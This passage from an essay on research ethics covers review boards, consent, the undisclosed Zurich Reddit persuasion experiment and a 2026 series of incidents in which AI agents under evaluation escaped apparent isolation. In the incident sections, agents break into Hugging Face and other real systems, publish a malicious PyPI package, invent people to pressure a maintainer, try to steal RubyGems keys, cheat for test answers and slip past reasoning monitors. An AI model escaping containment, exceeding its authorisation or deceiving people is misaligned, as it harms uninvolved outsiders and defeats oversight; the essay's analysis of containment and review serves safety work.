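The first premise is now easy to support. In the Linux case the harm was mostly wasted time and lost trust, and in Encore it was a risk of unknown size. But in the AI Security Institute evaluation that went wrong in 2026, agents acted against real people whom nobody had set out to study. According to the Menlo Report, which Narayanan and Zevenbergen quote, reviewers should look for "human-harming research", and that evaluation would qualify.

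Wu and Lu's experience is good evidence for independent review. They sincerely believed that their study involved no human subjects, but later concluded, "Do not trust ourselves on determining human research". The timing of review also matters. A conference reviews a study after it is finished and can refuse to publish it, but by then, in a censorship study, for example, website visitors' browsers may have already contacted blocked sites.

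The claim that only ethics boards can review these experiments is weaker, since a university could give another committee the same authority. Still, boards have some advantages over conference committees, which, as Narayanan and Zevenbergen note, disband every year and rarely include anyone trained in ethics.

Some people reject the conclusion because it would cover too much. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader objected that if the Linux study counted as an experiment on humans, a shop could not vary its prices to test the effect on sales. One of the four people who had complained about the study replied that any harmful effect of an experiment without consent is unethical, including wasted time, and had doubts about varying the shop's prices too. But wasted time is too low a threshold for a full review, because boards would have to review too many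 trivial cases. SIGCOMM's wording, an appreciable risk of substantial harm, sets a better threshold. It would plausibly have covered the early version of Encore, and it would cover an attack agent with a route to the public internet. Whether it would have covered the Linux study depends on how likely one thinks it was that a flawed patch would get through.

A more practical objection is that boards don't understand the work. CAIDA's *Ethical internet measurement canvas*, a set of slides from 2019, describes them as "often ill-informed about technology", and IEEE S&P warned that boards may never have encountered issues such as how to disclose a software flaw. Such a board might approve a dangerous project because the application looks tidy, or refuse a harmless one because it mentions "malware". But boards can bring in outside specialists, as they do for unfamiliar medical research. Technical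 knowledge is also not enough by itself, since the Linux paper's reviewers had plenty of it and still recommended acceptance. The objection does show that sending more applications to boards with the same members and forms would achieve little.

Delay is a more serious worry for AI than it was for Encore. A two-month review would use up about 30% to 50% of the 4 to 7 months that defenders have before open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones. Narayanan and Zevenbergen also worry that uncertainty about ethical approval leads researchers to abandon good projects, but they were writing about conferences that might reject finished work. An early decision by a board would reduce that uncertainty. A board could also clear isolated experiments quickly and reserve full review for agents that can reach other people's systems. The proposal would still delay some urgent projects.

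The remaining objection is that the work will move to places without boards, where some of it already happens. Narayanan and Zevenbergen mention one or more anonymous researchers who took over more than 400,000 routers and other devices to survey the internet, and no university committee could have stopped that. Companies do much of the most advanced AI testing, and a researcher with an open-weight model can work almost anywhere. Conferences can reach some of these people by asking all authors for evidence of prior review, but not those who don't need to publish. So even with a wider remit, university boards would not cover a large part of the field. That is a reason to add other forms of review, but it does little to justify leaving university experiments unreviewed. Students run many of those experiments, and the university's name gives them credibility.

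These replies mostly concern harm during an experiment. Asking boards to consider later misuse too would mean changing the clause on long-range effects, and the objections to that are stronger. A board has no special ability to predict what criminals will do with a paper, and one that tried might start refusing research that was merely uncomfortable. A narrower change would let it ask whether the researchers plan to release something that a stranger could use against a victim without much further work. The board could get a fairly definite answer from the research plan and a technical adviser, without guessing at the long-range effects of an idea.

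## Consent from owners, users and bystanders

The Linux maintainers and the visitors whose browsers ran Encore could both object that nobody had asked for their consent. It is less obvious whom to ask when testing an attack agent, because several groups have a stake in the test, and researchers can easily mistake one group's permission for permission from all of them.

### Consent, authorisation and legal permission

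Informed consent is agreement to take part in research, and the Menlo Report's principle of respect for persons requires it. Adults normally give consent only for themselves.

A system's owner can authorise others to test it. A company does this when it hires penetration testers, usually in a document that lists the machines they may attack. This authorisation covers the company's property, not the people who use it. A landlord can let a locksmith try to pick the building's front door, but can't consent to a search of the tenants' flats.

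Legal permission means only that no law forbids an act, not that the people affected have consented to it. In many places it is legal to tell a stranger online that you are a nurse when you aren't, but the stranger has not agreed to be deceived. Researchers might also break a privacy law even though everyone in the study consented.

A test of an attack agent may need agreement from at least five groups:

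| Who | What the test could do to them | How to get agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The system's owner | Damage or interrupt its machines | Written authorisation |
| Users with data on the system | Expose their messages, records or passwords | Ask them, or remove their data first |
| Staff who respond to alarms | Cost them time and sleep, and test their performance | Tell them, or agree in advance on unannounced drills |
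| Outside services, such as an email provider | Send them unwanted traffic or attack them | Ask each one, or block the agent's access |
| The model's maker | Use its product for attacks | Follow its terms, or make a special arrangement |

Researchers seeking consent can easily overlook security staff. If an agent sets off an alarm, the analyst who responds is taking part in an experiment that perhaps only their manager approved. If the researchers also record how quickly the analyst reacts, the analyst is probably a human subject.

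### The Zurich experiment

r/changemyview is a forum on Reddit, with nearly four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing can award it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments there that language models had written, and told nobody.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) compares three ways of writing the comments. Some came from models that saw only the post. For others, a separate model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be personalised. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, those based on the post alone 17%, and those from the trained model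 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by people.

These results are uncertain because they cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers had commented on when they wrote the draft. The researchers left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum. If people tended to delete a post when they disliked the replies, the success rates would be too high.

The accounts also used false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) wrote in *META* that one account posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, so someone presumably approved an invented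 first-person account of statutory rape.

The researchers also gave a model false information. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for guessing users' personal details, which state that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although they had done neither.

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have complied with its rules without changing the experiment. They went ahead anyway because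 the committee's advice was not binding.

The committee had also reviewed a rather different study from the one that took place. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the committee considered the study as one of four in a project on reducing political polarisation. The moderators say that the committee authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Unlike the ethics board at Minnesota, which had not recognised the problem, the Zurich committee recognised most of it but had no power to make the researchers address it.

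On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators about it. The moderators complained to the university, asking it to apologise, do what it could to prevent publication, and make researchers get moderators' permission before any future study that interacts with users. On 26 April the moderators told the forum. By then the university had formally warned the lead researcher but had defended publication, arguing that the project had produced important insights and the risks were "minimal". Within days Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before experiments on them.

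### When deception can be justified

The researchers had a serious argument for secrecy. People can behave differently when they know that someone may be trying to persuade them, and a real manipulator gives no warning. The researchers told the forum that experiments with consent therefore can't show how people behave when they are unaware of the attempt.

Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) is an interview with Samia Hurst, a bioethicist who sits on Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics. She would waive consent only if:

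- the risk is no greater than people face in daily life;
- no other method can answer the question;
- the knowledge is worth it;
- the researchers tell participants as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

For research inside a community, Hurst would also require permission from whoever looks after it, which here means the moderators.

The Zurich experiment probably fails on risk. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist alone would have disqualified it. She concedes that a committee might not have foreseen that, but the researchers didn't need to foresee it, because they read the comments. They also never asked the moderators for permission, which the moderators say they would have refused. These moderators were hardly hostile to research. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes one who pointed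 to a list of studies the forum had helped with. This weakens the objection that requiring permission would let moderators veto research that might embarrass them.

It is harder to judge whether another method would have worked, but later studies help to answer that question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people who knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. After four weeks of ordinary use, some got a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. The Zurich team was therefore right that artificial settings can mislead, here by a factor of about ten, but Velez and colleagues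 found this with consenting participants.

Researchers can get consent to deception. The participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent without learning whether their partner was a person or a machine. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* used volunteers from a recruitment website who had said at sign-up, often months earlier, that they were willing to join studies involving deception. On that website, 87% of people had agreed to this.

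None of these designs quite reproduces the Zurich experiment, in which people who had not joined any study believed they were arguing with other people. Studying that exact situation may require some secrecy, but it does not require invented trauma or secret profiling. The profiling was the most intrusive part of the method, and it made no clear difference (18% against 17%). The experiment would have been much easier to defend with the moderators' permission and without false identities or profiling.

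Between April 2025 and January 2026, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*) gave Reddit users small awards and a line of praise. They had approval from an ethics board but did not have the users' consent. One of their accounts looked like an ordinary user's and the other was openly a bot. They avoided politics, mental health and other sensitive topics, so the deception was mild. The awards may still have had an unintended effect, as people who received one from the bot's "lottery" went on to post less than people who received nothing. That difference could be chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for them.

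### Whether debriefing repairs the deception

Debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what really happened, can correct false beliefs and let people withdraw their data. It works best when researchers can reach everyone quickly, as in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Its consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving.

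In the Zurich case, some users did not learn of the experiment for about five months, until the moderators announced it. The announcement gave addresses for questions and complaints but no procedure for withdrawing data. People who had only read the discussions may never have seen the announcement.

Even a prompt debriefing can't give people back the choice of whether to take part, and it can damage their trust. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether members of the forum would still trust that they were talking to people. Keeping quiet would have been worse, since members would then have trusted the forum wrongly. But the damage to trust results from the deception, so researchers should take it into account before they start. They can't use debriefing to justify a deception, only to make a justified one less harmful.

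After a test of an attack agent, a debriefing may be enough for some of the people affected but not for others. If staff agreed beforehand to occasional drills, their employer may only need to tell the analyst the next morning that the alarm was a drill. A debriefing is of little use to a user whose files the agent has deleted.

### A live test with the owner's agreement

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked for consent before they started. They had ten professional testers and several AI agents test the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in everyday use. The stronger version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine flaws and came second overall, behind one of the professionals. It cost about $59 an hour, close to their figure of $60 for a professional.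 A cheaper version cost $18 an hour and beat half of the professionals.

The university authorised the test, and its published policy on reporting security flaws protected testers who followed the rules. An ethics board approved the study. The ten professionals consented to having their sessions recorded and received $2,000 each. The university's IT staff knew about the test and, before publication, helped fix the flaws it uncovered.

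A member of the research team watched each agent throughout and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection, while a member of the IT staff watched the network. The rules put outside companies and cloud services off limits, and banned phishing and anything likely to lock people out of their accounts. Lin and colleagues saw no agent break these rules.

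Telling the IT staff made the test less realistic. Staff approved some actions by hand that the network's defences would otherwise have blocked, so the results don't show how well the agents would do against defenders trying to stop them. The loss of realism seems justified because thousands of people depend on the network.

The ethics statement covers the participants, the target and the agent, but not the network's users or whether they agreed to the test. The test reached information about those users. One professional found a way to list all the department's students and staff, including home addresses, and another finding exposed a directory of 27,000 users. ARTEMIS also got into a directory and reported at least one exposed login.

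Asking 27,000 users for consent would have been impractical, and they benefited when the university fixed the flaws. An ethics board could reasonably have waived their consent under the conditions the Menlo working group relied on, if the researchers kept only the personal data they needed to prove each flaw. It would still have been better to send users a short notice that a supervised security test would take place that term, with an address for questions, since this would have taken very little effort.

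The ethics statement doesn't mention any agreement from the model makers either. Two of the other agents refused the task outright, while ARTEMIS carried it out using some of the same models. A model's refusal is not a decision by its maker, and models sometimes refuse legitimate work, but a refusal is a good reason to ask the company.

### What the law and the model makers allow

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under it for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. The policy does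 not protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner, even if they call it research.

The policy guides federal prosecutors and does not change the law, so states can still prosecute and companies can still sue. The policy also doesn't require anyone's consent, so a researcher might qualify after probing a system whose owner never agreed. Researchers who run an attack agent on strangers' computers would probably struggle to qualify, because it's hard to call a test "designed to avoid harm" when nobody knows what the agent will do.

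Model makers also set rules. Jaidka and Ahmed say OpenAI's usage policies restrict false online engagement and require users to disclose when others are dealing with an automated system. The Zurich team used an OpenAI model, among others, and its comments plainly conflicted with such rules. Breaking a company's terms is not usually a crime, but the company can close the researcher's account, which may end the project.

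This has led to proposals for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. They suggested that independent bodies could help decide who qualifies. Otherwise, a company would be judging the good faith of people whose findings might embarrass it.

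A safe harbour of this kind makes sense for someone testing a model through their own account. It doesn't solve the problem of consent in tests that reach other people's systems, because a model maker can waive only its own claims, not those of a hospital whose systems are broken into. A safe harbour for attack agents should therefore require written authorisation from the target's owner.

### Whether the owner's authorisation is enough

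Professional penetration testing has long relied on the owner's authorisation alone. The owner controls the machines, pays for any damage to them and answers to the users. Human testers don't know their route in advance, because the owner hires them to find one. On this view, an AI agent whose route nobody can predict is no different from a human tester.

The comparison is fair up to a point. The ten professionals in the university test chose their own routes, and nobody thinks their unpredictability made the university's authorisation worthless. But Lin and colleagues could tell them to pause and ask for permission if an action seemed more likely to do harm than good. A professional understands such an instruction and risks their career by ignoring it. Happe and colleagues point out that an agent may also follow instructions planted in a web page it reads, and so attack a different website.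 The owner of the original target had no power to authorise that attack.

An owner can authorise an agent to test a defined set of machines without specifying its route through them. If technical barriers keep the agent inside the owner's machines, the owner can understand the worst that could happen there and accept it. The authorisation is much weaker if the boundary exists only in the agent's instructions, or depends on a student noticing in time that the agent has crossed it. Student supervision worked in the university test, which used models from 2025, but a faster and more capable agent would leave the supervisor less time to react.

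The authorisation should also name the model the agent uses and lapse when the researchers replace it, because a stronger model can make the same agent much more dangerous. Owners need to be able to withdraw consent, so someone on their side should be able to stop the agent without first reaching the researchers.

Under those conditions, the owner's authorisation is enough for a system that holds no real people's data and isn't connected to anyone else's systems. On a live network, the authorisation covers what the agent may do to the machines, but the researchers still have to justify exposing the users' data. They can either ask the users for consent or persuade an independent reviewer that they can't reasonably ask and that the risk is small.

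## Harm to outsiders while an experiment is running

The owner of a system can accept risks only to that system. In 2026, AI agents that laboratories were testing or training repeatedly attacked systems whose owners had not authorised it. Containment, the measures that keep an experiment from affecting anything outside the laboratory, had failed or was missing. The laboratories did not intend the attacks, and one went unnoticed for about seven months.

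### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that the company didn't know which model the agent used. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

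OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack flawed software. It ran its models with reduced safeguards to find out the most they could do, so that it could choose suitable safeguards for release. It assumed that its "highly isolated" test environment would contain the models. They had no direct internet access, but they found a way to get it and then looked for the test answers on other companies' systems.

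OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a follow-up published on 26 August, reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In July, OpenAI had counted four accounts that the agents used on services other than Hugging Face. None of this improved the models' scores, because most of the agents had already got the correct answers by cheating.

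OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using internet access that it should not have had. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents brought down an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The people leading that response didn't know how much the agents had been doing. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI notified the company and the public on 21 July.

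OpenAI then locked away the research model that had done most of the damage and delayed its largest training runs. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's evaluations

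The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July. By the next day, it had found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations in total. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these exercises before it releases a model, to help design safeguards. The security firm Irregular had built the environments. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither company knew this because of a misunderstanding between them.

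One fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

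Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July but could at first reach only two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It found this incident while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator investigating the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. On 9 September, it reported that it had notified everyone affected, and that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records belonging to the company it attacked.

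The update also changed the explanation. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude had treated the real systems as part of a simulation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite plenty of evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate briefing might therefore not have protected the outsiders in that case.

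Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and restarted them with several independent protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices the company now also asks outside testers to follow, including no internet access by default and live monitoring.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the model makers' filters against cyber misuse. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models.

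According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions outside the task, some of them against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. Linux maintainers had objected to receiving deliberately flawed patches in 2020, but the researchers who sent them had at least meant to withdraw them. The maintainer refused Mythos 5's code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

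On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within about an hour. Before publishing its report, the institute told GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of the activity had happened, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding checks that each task can be solved as intended.

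### RubyGems

Ruby programmers download packages of ready-made code from a public service called RubyGems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx reported in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (11 September 2026) that AI agents had flooded the service with more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. The agents had also tried to steal users' API keys, which let a program act on a user's behalf. The researchers couldn't tell whether the attempt had succeeded, because they could see only the public packages, not OpenAI's internal records.

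The researchers' evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. For example, hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the activity resembled an earlier incident on public wikis that OpenAI had acknowledged. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that RubyGems could not tell who had written the packages. But OpenAI has since confirmed the incident. In Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), the company says its agents were apparently using the service to reach public data during a training run, and calls their tasks "benign".

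The tasks may well have been harmless, since many of the packages collected public documents from British councils. But the word "benign" describes only the tasks OpenAI gave the agents and not their effect on RubyGems, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the attempted theft. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also found activity by OpenAI's agents on its sites. Willison quotes its account, which includes unauthorised edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

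The RubyGems case is hard for ethical review because nobody had set out to test an attack. OpenAI describes agents that normally write reports and fill in spreadsheets. A university or company that reviews only projects labelled "offensive" would not have reviewed this one. It would be better to choose which projects to review by what an agent can do and what it can access.

### What a reviewer could have asked

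People could have seen that the tests needed more protection without predicting these particular attacks. Asking a few ordinary questions would have revealed most of the problems.

A reviewer should ask whether an experiment's agents need internet access. AISI would have answered that its agents had to download tools, and the reviewer could have suggested installing them beforehand. The Toronto worm, for example, ran in an isolated laboratory. Anthropic would have answered that its models had no access, so the reviewer would have needed to ask who had checked. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second barrier. OpenAI could have answered both questions well and still been wrong, so a reviewer should also ask what would limit the damage if the isolation failed.

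A reviewer should also ask when someone last assessed the risk, and for which model. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its figures show how much the model mattered:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

Some agents reused accounts that others had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the percentages are rough. Even so, 44 clean runs with the other five models would not have been a reason for a reviewer to trust Mythos 5.

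Whether a task can be solved turned out to matter for safety as well as for the quality of the test, because an agent that never gives up and can't succeed by permitted means will tend to try forbidden ones. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another during the incident. At AISI, some instructions wrongly implied that a task had no solution within the rules.

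Checking that a task has a solution is only a partial remedy. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, and a test of the strongest models has to include tasks that no model has yet solved. A reviewer can still ask for a time limit and an acceptable way for the agent to give up. The Anthropic runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, a long time to leave an attack agent unsupervised.

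The instructions should also state what the agent may attack. None of the four sets of instructions in the Anthropic incidents did so. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that there is no internet. This takes no extra work, although the results with Mythos 5 suggest that such an instruction won't stop every model.

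Nobody was watching closely enough in any of these cases to stop the agent in time. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic mostly ran automated checks on a sample of records afterwards, and AISI relied on its general security monitoring.

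Monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch the same behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask what the monitor looks at, and not accept one that depends entirely on the model's own account. The reviewer should also ask who has the authority to stop the test. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and July but didn't give the full picture to anyone who would have stopped the evaluations.

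### Do the incidents condemn permissive testing?

The evaluations that went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI combined a very capable model, an instruction to attack and reduced safeguards. AISI's test also allowed open internet access, and Willison found the attacks in it "entirely unsurprising" given that combination. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. On this evidence, the tests exposed outsiders to a danger that ordinary use of the same models would mostly not have created.

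AISI draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that it exists to find this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. Evaluators also need to know how a model behaves without safeguards, because safeguards can fail and people can remove them from open-weight models. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon. Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which is a reason for more demanding tests.

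Both arguments are partly right, because "permissive conditions" covers two separate decisions. Measuring what a model can do often requires switching off its safeguards, but it usually doesn't require letting the agent reach outsiders. After the incidents, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulation was more informative than the original incident, which was a single run, and it put nobody outside the company at risk.

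Simulations lose some realism. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet. A live test might settle that question. But if AISI had asked an ethics board in advance to approve a live test of whether an agent would deceive a volunteer maintainer, the board should have refused, for the same reasons that applied to the Zurich experiment on Reddit. The institute's accidental findings are worth publishing, but they can't justify a risk that nobody could have approved beforehand. Researchers could learn much of the same from maintainers who agreed to work on a mock project.

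OpenAI's agents got out of an environment without direct internet access, so running a strong model with reduced safeguards puts outsiders at some risk even in a closed laboratory. The six runs that Anthropic first found were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but a company that runs such tests hundreds of thousands of times should expect some failures. The risk may be worth taking to decide whether a new model is safe to release, but it is harder to justify for a comparison of two test networks, which was the purpose of AISI's evaluation.

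### Accident and negligence

A harm is an excusable accident if the people who caused it took reasonable care, and negligent if they failed to take the care that someone in their position should have taken. Negligence does not require an intention to do harm, but criminal hacking usually requires some kind of intent, so a laboratory could have been careless without committing a crime. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who points out that the law covers people who "knowingly" hack a website and is still unclear about AI.

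The escape is the part of the Hugging Face incident that looks most like an accident, since the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. The events after 5 July look much less like one. By then OpenAI had seen unexpected internet access and an outage, and it restarted the evaluations without the monitors it already used elsewhere. The staff who handled the outage may have acted reasonably on what they knew. But a company is responsible for getting warnings to the right people, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

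Anthropic's failure was simpler. It relied on isolation that did not exist, which a basic check would have shown, and it did not notice for months. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress complained that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, as Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. It deserves credit for looking voluntarily and for correcting its first account, but the original setup was still not careful.

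AISI's conduct is the hardest to judge. It openly accepted the risk, and it found the problem much faster than the companies did. Its defence is that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice among evaluators. Common practice is relevant because it shows what competent people thought was safe, but a whole field can be careless at once. AISI had better information than almost anyone about how quickly these models were improving, so failing to reconsider whether the practice was still safe was probably negligent, though less seriously than ignoring a warning. Too little is public about how OpenAI supervised the training run behind the RubyGems attack to judge that case.

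If anything, Anthropic's revised explanation makes containment more important, even though it might seem to move some of the blame from the company to the model. A model that reasons its way past evidence of harm needs a firmer barrier around it. The standard of care has also risen since July 2026, because a laboratory that runs the same kind of test in the same way can no longer plausibly say that it didn't expect an agent to attack strangers in order to pass.

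### What a laboratory owes the people affected

Stopping the agent comes first. After that, the laboratory should tell the people affected as soon as it has good reason to think that its agent reached them, even if it doesn't yet understand how. The delays varied widely:

| Incident | Outsiders first affected | Laboratory noticed | Those affected told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 July | 19 July | 21 July |
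| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23–24 July | 27 July, for two of the three |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August |
| RubyGems | May | Unclear | September |

Most of the delay came before the laboratories noticed, so better monitoring would have helped the victims more than faster letters.

The RubyGems case shows how a delay in warning outsiders can leave them at risk. OpenAI's agents tried to steal keys through a flaw that RubyGems didn't fix until July, after someone else had found it. If OpenAI had known in May what its agents were doing and told RubyGems, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw about two months earlier and checked whose keys were at risk. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possible explanations for the silence. Either OpenAI still couldn't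 find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. OpenAI told Reuters that it was still reviewing its agents' activity, so it may not have found the attack. That would still be a serious failing, because a laboratory can't warn anyone about an attack it doesn't know its agents made.

A useful notice tells the victim what the agent took, changed or left behind, since the laboratory usually has the best record of this. Hugging Face had to reconstruct much of the attack on its own before anyone told it whose agents were responsible. If an agent copies a company's user data, the users may be victims too. Often only the company can reach them, so the laboratory should tell it exactly whose records were involved.

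Someone also has to pay for the repairs. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave Hugging Face's staff access to a programme that lets approved defenders use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions. This may have helped, but access to OpenAI's own products is not obviously fair compensation for breaking into someone's servers. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, as well as the details of the attack for others to study.

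His figure was for building defences generally, so it is a poor measure of what Hugging Face itself had lost. A more modest rule would require the laboratory to pay the reasonable costs of investigation and repair, including volunteers' time. An open-source maintainer who spends a weekend dealing with an agent's false identities has no legal department to seek compensation on their behalf. A reviewer could require the laboratory to set money aside before the test, when it can't yet dispute a particular victim's claim.

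The laboratory also owes the public an account, since others may be running the same kind of test. Fortune (2026) reported within days of the July disclosure that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's, which is good evidence that such openness protects people.

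So far, these duties are mostly moral. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). As drafted, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the incident it cites. An exemption for tests makes sense if their effects stay inside the laboratory, but it should end as soon as an agent reaches someone else's system.

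## Harm from later misuse of the results

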